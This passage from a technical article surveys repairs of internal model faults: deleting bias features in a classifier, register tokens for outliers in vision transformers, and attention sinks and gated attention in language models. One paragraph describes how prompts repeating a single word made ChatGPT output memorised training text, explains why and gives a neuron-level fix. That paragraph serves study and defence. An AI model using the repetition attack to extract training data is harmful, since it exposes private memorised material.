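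|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| Features deleted | 88.5% | 54.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Features deleted, then further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

Deletion alone produced most of the improvement. It lowered accuracy by 6.8 points on biographies that fit the pattern and raised it by 60 points on those that break it, so it improves overall accuracy once more than about one biography in ten breaks the pattern. Further training recovered some of the loss and brought accuracy for profession level with that of a classifier trained on balanced data, though worst-group accuracy was still slightly lower, at 89.0% against 91.9%. This training used the same one-sided data that had produced the fault, but with the gender features deleted, it improved the classifier's use of the remaining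 features.

Deleting autoencoder features raised accuracy for profession much more than deleting neurons. Marks and colleagues gave up on applying SHIFT to neurons because hardly any had a meaning that a person could recognise. They also tried using the balanced test data to pick the 55 neurons most responsible for detecting gender, but deleting those raised accuracy for profession only to 75.5%. Deleting 55 autoencoder features chosen in the same way raised it to 88.5%, matching the result for features chosen by people. Worst-group accuracy was lower, however, at 62.9% against 76.0% for the human choice, which was made without the balanced data.

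The example suits human judgement because gender is easy to recognise in a text and there were only 67 features to inspect. The autoencoders also missed between 1% and 15% of the variation in the model's activity, and nobody can inspect a misleading cue in the part they missed. But unlike pruning neurons tied to one dataset, SHIFT gives a developer a reason for each deletion that doesn't depend on a test score.

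### Keeping a concept out during training

A developer who already knows which concept to avoid can remove it before the model learns to rely on it. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) call this concept ablation fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, the developer subtracts the concept's direction d as in pruning, but from the model's internal activity h instead of from its weights:

h′ = h − (h·d)d

If a last layer with weights w takes h′ as input, the gradient for w is a multiple of h′ and so has no component along d. Training therefore cannot change how strongly the layer responds to the concept. A new layer that starts with no weight along d will still not respond to that direction if the developer later restores it.

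The further training in SHIFT works on the same principle, but SHIFT first lets the classifier learn the fault, so researchers can see which features to look for. Concept ablation fine-tuning requires knowing the direction from the start, and it blocks only that direction. If the model represents gender in several places, it can still learn to rely on gender during training, just as a classifier can infer someone's gender from a first name after losing access to the pronouns. Concept ablation fine-tuning leaves the data unchanged, unlike retraining on filtered data, which removes examples of the unwanted behaviour.

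### Features or weights

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, separated the two possible locations of the fault by building mixed networks. They trained one network on birds with random backgrounds and another on birds whose backgrounds almost always matched. In parallel they trained networks that shared their early layers with one of these but learned their later layers from the other kind of data. From the shares of the damage that they report for ResNet-18, a common image network, one can work out the error on pictures with random backgrounds:

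| | Last layer trained on random backgrounds | Last layer trained on matching backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Features trained on random backgrounds | 2.1% | about 2.2% |
| Features trained on matching backgrounds | about 7.5% | 18.2% |

Training the last layer on misleading pictures did almost no harm when the features came from the unbiased data. The error was large only when both the features and the last layer had been trained on pictures with matching backgrounds. The fault on Waterbirds therefore comes from combining features that make the background easy to use with a last layer that uses it.

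A repair can target either the last layer or the earlier layers that produce its features. Correcting only the last layer removed about two thirds of the extra error in ResNet-18 and between 67% and 80% across four network designs. Most of the remaining error came from the block of layers just before it, where the network had lost some of the useful information. Training most of the network on unbiased data produced better features and removed nearly all the extra error, even when the last layer was trained on misleading pictures. For a developer with a finished model and a few hundred balanced pictures, the last layer is the sensible place to start.

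The layers that learn the misleading cue also vary. Tsoy and Konstantinov found that networks usually learned a watermark in the corner of a picture in earlier layers than the link between gender and hair colour, and that the layers depended on the network's architecture too. They conclude that repairs aimed at particular layers should be specific to the dataset and the architecture, so a developer would have to measure again before reusing a choice of layer on another model.

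## Outlier tokens in vision transformers: one fault, four remedies

The Waterbirds classifiers didn't need the background, so a developer lost little by making them ignore it. Vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to pictures, have a fault that is harder to remove because it involves a few neurons that do something the model needs. These neurons act in tokens that should hold information about parts of the picture, and that information is lost.

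### Patches that lose their content

A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide, and treats each patch as a token. An additional class token summarizes the whole picture. This summary is enough to name the main object, but other tasks also need the patch tokens, such as assigning every pixel to a category (segmentation) or estimating how far away each point is.

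DINOv2 is a family of vision transformers that Meta trained on unlabelled images. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 2% of the patch tokens in the largest DINOv2 model end up as vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These outlier tokens mostly lie in uniform background areas, where a patch looks much like its neighbours. The class token attends strongly to them, so a map of its attention shows bright specks in the background.

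Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single tokens to find out what the outliers contain. The classifiers identified a patch's position in the picture 41.7% of the time from an ordinary patch token, but only 22.8% of the time from an outlier. Outliers were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels. But they were much better for identifying the type of aircraft in a picture, with 79.1% accuracy from a single outlier token compared with 17.1% from an ordinary one. The researchers concluded that the model reuses the tokens of dispensable patches to store and process information about the whole picture. They consider this a problem only because it happens inside the patch tokens.

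The damage is most obvious in object discovery, where a program called LOST finds the main object in a picture by comparing patches, without any labels. LOST located the object in 61.9% of the pictures in one collection when it used features from DINO, which has no outliers, but in only 35.3% when it used features from DINOv2, the newer model meant to improve on DINO.

### Finding the neurons and moving the outliers

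In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of the outliers in OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of OpenAI's CLIP that learned to match pictures with captions. Their version had 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each. They measured the length of the longest patch vector after each attention and MLP block, averaged over 1,000 pictures. This length jumped after the MLP of layer 6, and the class token began to attend strongly to single patches only after that. The long vectors therefore seem to cause the odd attention.

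The researchers then compared how active the layer 6 neurons were at the most extreme outlier and at a randomly chosen ordinary patch. At the outlier, most neurons had activity close to zero and fewer than ten were very active. The same few neurons stood out across pictures, and within each picture they were active at all the outliers and hardly anywhere else.

Some neurons in earlier layers were already active at the places where outliers would later appear. Jiang and colleagues therefore ranked all neurons up to layer 5 by

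score = average over pictures of (the neuron's mean activity at the outlier positions)

and called the top ten register neurons. To test whether these neurons determine where outliers appear, they picked a patch at random. For each register neuron they took its highest activity anywhere in the picture, copied that value to the chosen patch and set the neuron to zero at all other patches. The chosen patch became an outlier and drew the class token's attention, and the old outliers disappeared. By choosing several patches, the researchers could even arrange the outliers in the shape of a heart.

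The same procedure with randomly chosen neurons had little effect, even when the researchers gave them the high activity values of the register neurons, so strong activity alone doesn't create an outlier. Register neurons differ from other neurons in the vector that each adds to the running sum, which has very large entries in a few particular positions. In the large version of DINOv2, the researchers found fewer than 25 such neurons in layer 17 and edited 45 neurons in all to move the outliers.

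Another experiment shows how thoroughly an outlier erases a patch. Writing the name of one object on a picture of another can mislead CLIP, and did so 50.5% of the time in a collection of about 1,000 such pictures. Jiang and colleagues located the text with a text-recognition program and moved the outliers onto it, which cut the figure to 7.5%. Painting over the text with its average colour cut it to 7.6%.

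### What the model loses when the neurons are zeroed

Pruning the ten neurons that cause the fault in OpenCLIP makes the model much less accurate at classifying images. Jiang and colleagues set the neurons to zero and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, where the model has to pick the right one of 1,000 category names for each photograph without having trained on the task. Accuracy fell from 71.3% to 55.6%.

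A likely reason is that a head's attention weights always sum to 1. Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its weight on an outlier and 0.4 on all other tokens together. If the outlier is removed and the other scores stay the same, the other tokens' combined weight rises to 1, and the head passes on 2.5 times as much of their content. Later layers were not trained on such outputs. Language models similarly tend to put a lot of attention on a token of little importance.

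The researchers could restore the accuracy with a constant. They moved the outlier to an extra token and averaged over 1,000 pictures what each head reads from that token: a key, which determines how much attention the token attracts, and a value v′, which is what it contributes. They then zeroed the register neurons and gave every head this fixed key and value as one more thing to attend to:

head output = Σ αⱼ vⱼ + α′v′

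Accuracy returned to 71.3%, and no layer still contained outliers. The weight α′ can vary between pictures, but v′ is always the same. Object naming in OpenCLIP therefore depends on having somewhere for attention to go, but doesn't seem to depend on anything an outlier records about the particular picture. Similarly, a developer can replace the output of some heads with a fixed vector but not with zero.

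Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024), in *SINDER*, go further and argue that outliers contain hardly any information about the picture. In 500 pictures, the outliers of the largest DINOv2 had an average length of 434, against 57.6 for ordinary tokens, and the average outliers of two different pictures pointed in almost the same direction, only 5.5 degrees apart. That seems to contradict the aircraft experiment, but a short calculation, which neither group makes, shows that both can be right. Two vectors of length 434 that are 5.5 degrees apart differ by

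2 × 434 × sin(2.75°) ≈ 42

which is nearly three quarters of the entire length of an ordinary token. The outliers can share a direction and still differ enough for a classifier to tell one aircraft from another. Whether DINOv2 itself uses these differences is a separate question, because Jiang and colleagues tested the constant only on OpenCLIP.

### Giving the function a place of its own

Darcet and colleagues had already proposed a remedy that keeps the function and changes only where the model carries it out. They added a few tokens called registers, which don't correspond to any part of the picture. Registers start from learned values, take part in attention like other tokens, and are dropped at the end. They trained DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III (which learns from labelled pictures) with and without registers. With registers, all three models had no outliers among their patch tokens.

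The function seems to have moved into the registers almost intact. The aircraft classifier reached 73.3% accuracy using outlier tokens from a DINOv2 model without registers, and 71.1% using the register from a DINOv2 model with one. Unlike deleting a function, moving it this way still gives the rest of the network what it relied on.

One register was enough to remove the visible specks, though accuracy on ImageNet kept improving with more. The researchers settled on four, which add less than 2% to the computation for each picture. That is a small addition for a new model, and *ViT-5* (2026), a vision transformer design, includes four registers as standard. Adding registers to an existing model means training it again from scratch. Meta trained the released DINOv2 models on 142 million pictures from a private collection, so most developers couldn't repeat the training even if they had the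 computers for it.

Jiang and colleagues achieved much the same result without training. They appended a single token filled with zeros and moved the outliers to it, by copying each register neuron's highest activity to the new token and zeroing that neuron everywhere else. They call this a test-time register. For the large version of DINOv2, Meta has released one model without registers and another trained with four, so a three-way comparison is possible:

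| DINOv2, large version | Unchanged | Trained registers | Test-time register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects (ImageNet), accuracy | 86.3% | 86.7% | 86.3% |
| Segmentation (ADE20k), overlap with the correct regions | 48.2% | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| Depth (NYUd), error | 0.387 | 0.382 | 0.378 |
| Object discovery (VOC 2007), objects located | 32.2% | 56.2% | 53.8% |

The first three rows show results from a simple layer trained on top of the frozen model. Both kinds of register improve these results only slightly, but they add more than 20 points in object discovery. The model with trained registers comes from a separate training run, so small differences between it and the others may not be due to registers. The test-time register gives a cleaner comparison because it uses the same weights as the unchanged model.

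Removing outliers doesn't help with every task that uses patches. A test-time register barely changed OpenCLIP's object-discovery score, from 30.8% to 30.9%, and in the earlier study trained registers lowered it slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%. For OpenCLIP, the object-discovery method LOST uses the values that the heads compute from the patches. Darcet and colleagues noticed that this step already filters out most of the outliers, so the specks in the attention map didn't harm this task. A test-time register in the image encoder of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, also left its average score on eight benchmarks unchanged at 46.2.

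In *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply test-time registers to image generation. Some image generators learn to produce a vision transformer's patch tokens, which another network then turns into a picture, so the generator has to learn any defective tokens too. The researchers measured quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real pictures, where lower is better. With tokens from SigLIP 2, Google's counterpart to CLIP, a test-time register improved FID from 5.89 to 4.63. The researchers also tried keeping the original tokens and leaving the most extreme 0.1% out of the training loss. This doesn't restore what the patches originally contained, and FID got slightly worse, at 6.06.

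The generator also developed outliers, mainly in its middle layers, and adding trained registers to it lowered FID from 5.89 to 5.33. Combining these with the test-time register gave an FID of 4.58, hardly better than the test-time register alone, and a second measure of picture quality got worse. The two remedies seem to overlap here, although registers in the generator helped more clearly in models that work directly on pixels.

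### Repairing a finished model with a little training

Wang and colleagues repaired the largest DINOv2 by fine-tuning, before anyone had identified the register neurons. They explained the fault by treating each layer as roughly a matrix that multiplies the token. A matrix stretches vectors more in some directions than in others, so after many layers a token can end up very long and pointing in the direction that the layers together stretch most. They calculated this direction from the weights alone, and from about layer 20 of 40 it closely matched the direction of the actual outliers.

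Any weight matrix can be written as

W = U S Vᵀ

where U and V contain directions and S is a list of stretching factors, one for each direction. Wang and colleagues trained only the factors. For each picture they found the first layer with outliers, computed for each outlier a weighted average of the patches around it, and adjusted the factors in the preceding ten layers to bring the outlier closer to that average. This took 30,000 unlabelled pictures and about six hours on a single V100, a graphics processor from 2017.

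The restrictions were necessary to preserve accuracy. When the researchers trained the factors in all matrices and layers, along with the constants that each layer adds, the model's nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet fell from 83.5% to 6.6%. Excluding the constants and the matrices that determine where heads attend brought it back to 80.1%, and limiting the training to ten layers at a time brought it to 83.5%. A limit of five layers preserved accuracy equally well but improved segmentation slightly less.

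Fine-tuning raised segmentation from 48.8% to 51.1%, whereas a version of the model with trained registers reached 49.0%. It also reduced depth error from 0.370 to 0.337, a larger improvement than registers gave. But when a more powerful network estimated depth from the same tokens, the fine-tuned model did slightly worse than the original, with an error of 0.249 compared with 0.242. Part of the benefit may therefore be that fine-tuning made the information easier for a simple layer to extract.

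This method removes the outliers without giving their function a new place, yet ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, far less than when Jiang and colleagues zeroed the neurons in OpenCLIP. Gradual training may have let the network learn to do the same job another way, perhaps in tokens that stayed below the outlier threshold. DINOv2 may also depend less on its outliers than OpenCLIP does. Zeroing the register neurons in DINOv2 and measuring the loss would help decide between these explanations.

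Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers*, combined fine-tuning with an architectural change. They made two copies of a finished model, a teacher that stays as it is and a student with 16 new registers. The method relies on the observation that when a picture shifts sideways, the defects don't shift along with it. The teacher processes ten versions of each picture, nine of them randomly shifted and sometimes mirrored. A program moves the resulting tokens back to their original places and averages them. A defect that affects a given patch in only one of the ten versions then counts for a tenth. The student sees only the original picture and learns to produce the averaged tokens, with the loss

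loss = 1 − (cosine similarity to the target) + (mean squared difference from the target)

Most of the student's weights stay frozen. Training changes only the registers, the numbers that encode each patch's position, the first layer, which turns pixels into tokens, and the last layer. It needs no labels and took 100 passes through the training images on four Ada 6000 GPUs.

In zero-shot segmentation, where CLIP finds the image regions that match a written category, the average score over eight tests rose from 32.2% to 41.9%. Most of this gain may have little to do with registers, because the teacher used a modified last layer that makes each patch attend more to its surroundings. CLIP with that modification alone scores 39.4%, and the student gained 2.4 points over this baseline.

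For DINOv2, the teacher had no such modification. The next table lists the changes the three repair studies report for this family, each relative to the unchanged model of the same size. A negative change in depth error is an improvement.

| Remedy | Model size | Segmentation | Depth error | ImageNet accuracy | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained registers | Large | +0.9 | −0.005 | +0.4 | Whole model from scratch |
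| Test-time register | Large | +0.9 | −0.009 | 0.0 | None |
| Trained registers | Giant | +0.2 | −0.003 | +0.6 | Whole model from scratch |
| Fine-tuned stretching factors | Giant | +2.3 | −0.033 | −0.2 | Six hours on one processor |
| Self-distilled registers | Base | +0.8 | −0.026 | Not reported | 100 passes on four processors |

The studies used different model sizes and test procedures, so only large differences between rows are meaningful. Even so, the remedies that need less compute were clearly no worse on segmentation and depth than retraining the whole model. A developer with a trained DINOv2 can try the test-time register first, since it doesn't change the weights and is easy to switch off. Fine-tuning the factors is worth the modest extra compute if segmentation matters more than a few tenths of a point in classification.

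### Which models have the fault

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original experiments and extended them to more models. Outliers appeared in the largest DINOv2 model and throughout the OpenCLIP and DeiT-III families, including small models, although Darcet and colleagues had linked outliers to large ones. The base version of OpenCLIP had longer outliers than a much bigger version. DINO and the two smaller versions of DINOv2 had none. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the fault, and neither study identified which part of the training does.

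They also found specks in the attention maps of the large DINOv2 where the final patch vectors looked normal, and warn against treating specks and abnormal vectors as the same. Jiang and colleagues observed that the outliers in that model shrink in the last layer, which probably explains this case, and so looked for them one layer earlier. Chen and colleagues report a more puzzling exception, that the defective tokens in CLIP and OpenCLIP are usually shorter than their neighbours. The groups may have measured the vectors at different points in the model. A developer who searches only for long vectors in the final output could miss the fault.

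Unusually long vectors can have a different role in other architectures. Swin and PVT process images in stages, merging patches along the way. In a small Swin model, the longest tokens were better than ordinary ones for reconstructing pixels. In a PVT model, the position of the longest tokens could be predicted from them with 100% accuracy, but they were worse than ordinary tokens for identifying the object. Registers are meant to take over information about the whole image, so there is little reason to expect them to help in PVT, and none of these studies tested this.

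Baxevanakis and colleagues could test the benefit of registers only in DINOv2, the one family with published versions of both kinds. Accuracy on ImageNet was higher with registers at every size:

| DINOv2 version | Without registers | With registers | Outliers in the version without registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 81.15% | 81.65% | No |
| Base | 84.33% | 84.71% | No |
| Large | 86.12% | 86.80% | Before the last layer |
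| Giant | 86.90% | 87.29% | Yes |

The small and base versions gained about as much as the giant one, although they had no outliers to remove. Most of the improvement in classification must therefore come from something else, such as the extra room for computation or differences between training runs. Two earlier results fit this explanation. Accuracy on ImageNet kept rising with additional registers after the first had removed the specks, and a test-time register, which only moves the outliers, didn't raise accuracy at all. The evidence for registers as a remedy for outliers comes from the tasks that use patches.

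A model trained with registers depends on them. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) replaced registers with their average values in a small DINOv2 model that has four. Replacing one hardly changed the model's output. When they replaced a second, the output's similarity to the original fell abruptly to about 0.5, and specks like those caused by outliers appeared in the attention maps. Testing registers one at a time would therefore be as misleading as it is for backup heads in language models. The evidence comes from only one small model, and the version of that model without registers has no clear outliers, so the specks may not be the same fault.

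### What registers don't repair

Moving the outliers out of the image patches doesn't make the class token match the object more often. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, checked whether the patch token most similar to the class token lay on the object. For a vision transformer trained on labelled images, it did so 42.7% of the time without registers and 41.5% with them. For OpenCLIP, the figures were 39.8% and 37.6%. An older kind of image network without attention reached 68.4%.

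The class token resembled the background, but the model didn't need the background to recognise the object. Accuracy didn't fall when the researchers covered the half of the patches most similar to the class token. They infer that information about the object spreads into background patches because these are numerous and easy to use as storage, and training rewards only a correct result for the whole image. This differs from the Waterbirds classifiers, which used the surroundings to predict the object.

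This tendency was present from the start of training, whereas the outliers in DINOv2 appeared only about a third of the way through. These were different models, but the timing supports the view of Shi and colleagues that outliers are a late symptom of a more general tendency. If so, registers treat a symptom rather than the underlying tendency.

To weaken this tendency, the researchers first restricted attention to small neighbourhoods in every layer. The share of pictures in which the most similar patch lay on the object rose from 50.1% to 59.8% in a small model, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9% because the model could no longer combine information from distant parts of the picture. They then left attention unrestricted and changed how the model forms its summary. For each number in the class token, the new version averages only the patches whose values change least when a filter smooths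 the patch's vector, which tend to be patches on the object. The same share rose from 42.7% to 55.1% in the model trained on labels and from 39.8% to 50.1% in OpenCLIP, and the long vectors disappeared. In smaller comparisons, accuracy on ImageNet stayed the same or rose slightly. Like trained registers, this change has to be in place when training begins, so it can't fix a finished model.

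## Attention sinks in language models: changing the architecture

The outliers in vision transformers seem to serve heads that need somewhere to put their attention. Heads in language models need this too, and most use the first token of the text, which is often just a start marker. Researchers call a token that attracts attention this way an attention sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the first token of a typical prompt.

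### Weights that must sum to one

A head turns its scores s into attention weights α with the softmax function:

αⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / Σ e^(sₖ)

These weights add up to 1 however low the scores are. If a head responds to apostrophes and the text has none, all four tokens might score −3. Each e^(−3) is about 0.05 and their sum is 0.20, so each token gets a weight of 0.25, and the head adds an average of four irrelevant tokens to the running sum. With an extra 1 in the denominator, each token would get a weight of 0.05/1.20 = 0.04, for a total of 0.17, and the head would add very little.

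A network can do the same with ordinary softmax. Suppose the text also has a start token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero. Since e⁰ = 1, this token adds 1 to the denominator and nothing to the output. It takes 0.83 of the attention and leaves 0.04 for each of the other four tokens. Trained models come close to this. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, a 2024 study, found that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and to the start token otherwise. The start token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest.

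### Massive activations

The first token attracts so much attention because its running sum contains a few enormous numbers. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls these numbers massive activations. In Llama-2-7B, the running sums for a short text contain about 40,000 numbers at each layer, with a median size of 0.2. At most four are massive, and the largest is about 2,600. The massive activations appear abruptly in the second layer and stay almost constant until the thirtieth of 32.

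Sun and colleagues set these numbers either to zero or to their average over 100 texts, at the layer where they first appear. Accuracy in the table is the average over five benchmarks.

| | Llama-2-7B, accuracy | Llama-2-7B, perplexity | Llama-2-13B, accuracy | Llama-2-13B, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 68.95% | 5.47 | 71.94% | 4.88 |
| Set to zero | 36.75% | infinite | 37.50% | 5,729 |
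| Set to the average | 68.94% | 5.47 | 71.92% | 4.88 |

Random guessing would score about 40% on these benchmarks, so zeroing a handful of activations destroyed both models' performance. Zeroing equally many activations of ordinary size did no harm. Replacing the massive activations with their averages is also harmless, so the models evidently depend on them but not on any information they carry about the text. OpenCLIP depends on its outliers for naming objects in much the same way. Using the averages does not repair the models, however, because it leaves the sink in place.

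### Long runs of one word

Massive activations make it harder to store a model's internal values with fewer bits. Sinks also make it harder to process very long texts, where developers save memory by keeping only the most recent tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) recounts that perplexity rises by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens are dropped, and that keeping four of them prevents this.

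When a user asks a model to repeat one word many times, some models eventually switch to unrelated text. In 2023, researchers used such prompts to make ChatGPT output passages it had memorised in training. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced the failure to the way a model recognises the first token. In Llama 2, attention heads in the first layer usually attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token can attend only to itself because no tokens precede it, and this gives it a recognisable output. One or two neurons in an early layer respond to that output by producing the massive activations.

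In a long run of the same word, the heads attend almost entirely to copies of the current token. Yona and colleagues prove that as the run grows, the output approaches that of a single token on its own. Text before the run delays this. Suppose ten earlier tokens each score 3 higher than a copy of the repeated word. Each then gets as much weight as e³, or about 20, copies. Together, the ten tokens have 91% of the weight after 20 copies, 17% after 1,000 and 2% after 10,000. In the experiments, false sinks appeared after about 450 repetitions in Llama-1-7B, 1,000 in Llama-2-7B, 1,200 in Mistral-7B and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B, though some words never produced them.

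A filter that rejects repetitive prompts would not be enough, because Yona and colleagues found that different tokens can have the same effect as repeated ones if they depend on the same first-layer head, as "Sch" and "Com" do in Llama 2. They therefore intervened at the neuron that writes the massive activations. While the model reads a prompt, their program records the neuron's value at the second token, where it is normally inactive, and copies that value to all later positions, including those of generated tokens. The first token remains a sink, but no other token can become one through this neuron. Pruning the neuron would also stop the false sinks, but it would remove massive activations that the model needs.

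The repair requires no training. On five benchmarks, Llama-2-7B's scores changed by between −0.2 and +1.0 points. Llama-1-7B lost 1.8 points on one benchmark and hardly changed on the others. Mistral-7B got worse on all five, by 0.5 to 1.1 points, which suggests that the repair slightly harms performance, though Yona and colleagues call the effects negligible. They demonstrate the benefit with sample outputs but don't measure how often the repair works. The repair may also need redesigning for other models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) concludes that sinks arise through different mechanisms in different architectures, because each part of the GPT-2 mechanism is missing from at least one model that still has sinks.

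### The case for sinks

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit how much attention mixes information between tokens. Each layer replaces part of a token's content with an average over other tokens, and after many layers the tokens may become too similar to tell apart. A head that attends to a nearly empty first token leaves the other tokens mostly unchanged. To test this, the researchers changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B and measured how far the change spread to other tokens. It spread much further when they removed the start token.

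If this explanation is right, sinks should be stronger in deeper models and in models trained on longer texts. The share of heads that put more than 80% of their attention on the first token was 46% in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. The researchers also trained small models on texts of different lengths. Those trained on 128 tokens at a time developed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts developed many.

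In another experiment, they trained a model with 120 million weights that always saw a start token in first position. Removing this token after training eliminated the sink and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. But a model trained without a fixed start token used whatever token came first as its sink and had a loss of 2.70. Training thus makes a model depend on a particular sink token, even though it could have learned to do without that token. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) makes a stronger case that sinks are necessary for tasks in which the model should act only when a trigger appears.

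These arguments apply to ordinary softmax, where a head has no other way to do nothing. A model whose architecture provides another way may not need sinks. Diffusion language models, which fill in a whole passage over several rounds, depend less on sinks, and *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that masking the main ones causes only minor losses. Pruning may also be possible in ordinary models if it targets heads instead of the sink. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the first token can be essential to a model even if some of the heads that mostly attend to it are expendable.

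### An extra term in the denominator

The simplest architectural remedy is the extra 1 from the worked example, which Evan Miller proposed in 2023. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use a more flexible version, in which every head learns its own term b:

αⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^b + Σ e^(sₖ))

When b = 0, this is softmax with 1 added to the denominator. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the term lets a head attend to no token. *Heads of Security* (2026) describes the calculation as adding one more score to the softmax, then discarding that score's share of the attention and leaving the other weights unchanged.

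The heads use this option. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) found that gpt-oss-20b puts 34% of its attention on the learned term in the half of its 24 layers where each token can attend to the whole preceding text. The average b in a layer ranged from 1.1 to 4.1, so the extra number in the denominator was typically between 3 and 60. A fixed 1 in the denominator gives a head the same freedom only if the head can raise or lower all its scores together.

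But the learned term doesn't fully replace the first token. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) still found first-token sinks in gpt-oss-20b, particularly in the middle layers. This is probably because the term has no value vector. It lets a head add nothing, but heads in ordinary models also get a small, nearly constant vector from the sink, and the model may need that constant. Sun and colleagues had tested a version that can provide it. They gave every head in GPT-2 a trainable key k′ and value v′ that belong to no token, much like the constants that replaced the outliers in OpenCLIP, and trained the model from scratch. No massive activations developed, and the model performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2, but they tried this only on a small model.

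MiniMax, a Chinese developer, tested a learned term like the one in gpt-oss for its own models. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the term absorbed much of the attention in some heads, while other heads continued to use the first token. Perplexity didn't clearly improve, so MiniMax left the term out.

### A gate on each head

A gate multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 variants. In the best one, the gated output is

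Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

where Y is the head's output before the output matrix, X is the current token's vector, W is a trainable matrix, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors number by number. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the gate is near zero, the head adds almost nothing, wherever its attention goes.

The main experiments used a model with 15 billion weights, of which 2.5 billion are active for each token. Qiu and colleagues trained every version from scratch on 400 billion tokens. The last column gives the largest number in the running sum, averaged over layers.

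| Version | Perplexity | MMLU | Attention on first token | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 6.026 | 58.79% | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| A gate for each number in a head's output | 5.761 | 60.82% | 4.8% | 94 |
| One gate for each head | 5.792 | 60.05% | 7.3% | 98 |
| Same gates for all heads | 5.801 | 60.06% | 30.1% | 286 |
| Gates that can't go below 0.5 | 5.900 | 60.05% | 45.1% | 892 |
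| Gates that ignore the current token | 5.917 | 59.02% | 36.4% | 471 |

The best version raised accuracy on school arithmetic from 52.9% to 55.3%. The improvement isn't due only to the model's larger size. The best version adds 201 million weights, but adding as many weights as extra attention heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953. A single gate per head lowered it much further while adding just 1.6 million weights. The gates increase training time by less than 2%.

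Gains were smaller in models with 1.7 billion weights, where the researchers shrank the MLP blocks to make room for the gates. After 3.5 trillion tokens, perplexity was 6.130 with gates and 6.180 without, and MMLU accuracy was 59.6% with gates and 59.1% without. The gates reduced loss by about 0.008, compared with 0.013 for the same design after 400 billion tokens.

Gates also made training more stable. When Qiu and colleagues doubled the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, perplexity in a deeper 1.7-billion-parameter model rose from 7.42 to 9.20 without gates, but only from 7.29 to 7.33 with them. In a longer run at the higher rate, training without gates failed. They suggest that gates help because smaller activations reduce rounding errors.

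### How much the sinks had to do with it

Judging roughly from the table, much of the improvement comes from something other than removing the sinks. The best gates lowered the loss by ln(6.026/5.761) = 0.045. Gates that can't go below 0.5 lowered it by 0.021, nearly half as much, although the sink remained almost as strong as before. Sharing gates between all heads achieved 85% of the full reduction but still left 30% of the attention on the first token.

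One possible reason the gate helps is that it makes a head more expressive. Without it, a head multiplies each token's vector by a value matrix and then by an output matrix, which is equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix. A gate between the two prevents them from being combined this way, because its effect depends on the current token. Qiu and colleagues obtained part of the gain with other changes at the same point, including normalising each head's output.

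More recent work also suggests that sinks do little harm to ordinary performance. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) describes two changes that help a stable sink form sooner. The changes add no weights and perform about as well as gated attention, even though they strengthen the sink that gating removes.

The benefit of gates is clearest on texts longer than those used in training. Qiu and colleagues first trained their models on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. At that length, the gated model scored 79.8% on a test of long-text abilities and the ungated one scored 79.5%. They then extended the limit to 128,000 tokens by rescaling how the models encode positions. At the full length, the gated model scored 58.8% and the ungated one 31.7%. The extension also reduced scores at 32,000 tokens, from 79.5% to 37.9% for the ungated model and from 79.8% to 72.9% for the gated one. The researchers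 suspect that the rescaling disrupts the attention scores that maintain the sink, but they have no rigorous explanation.

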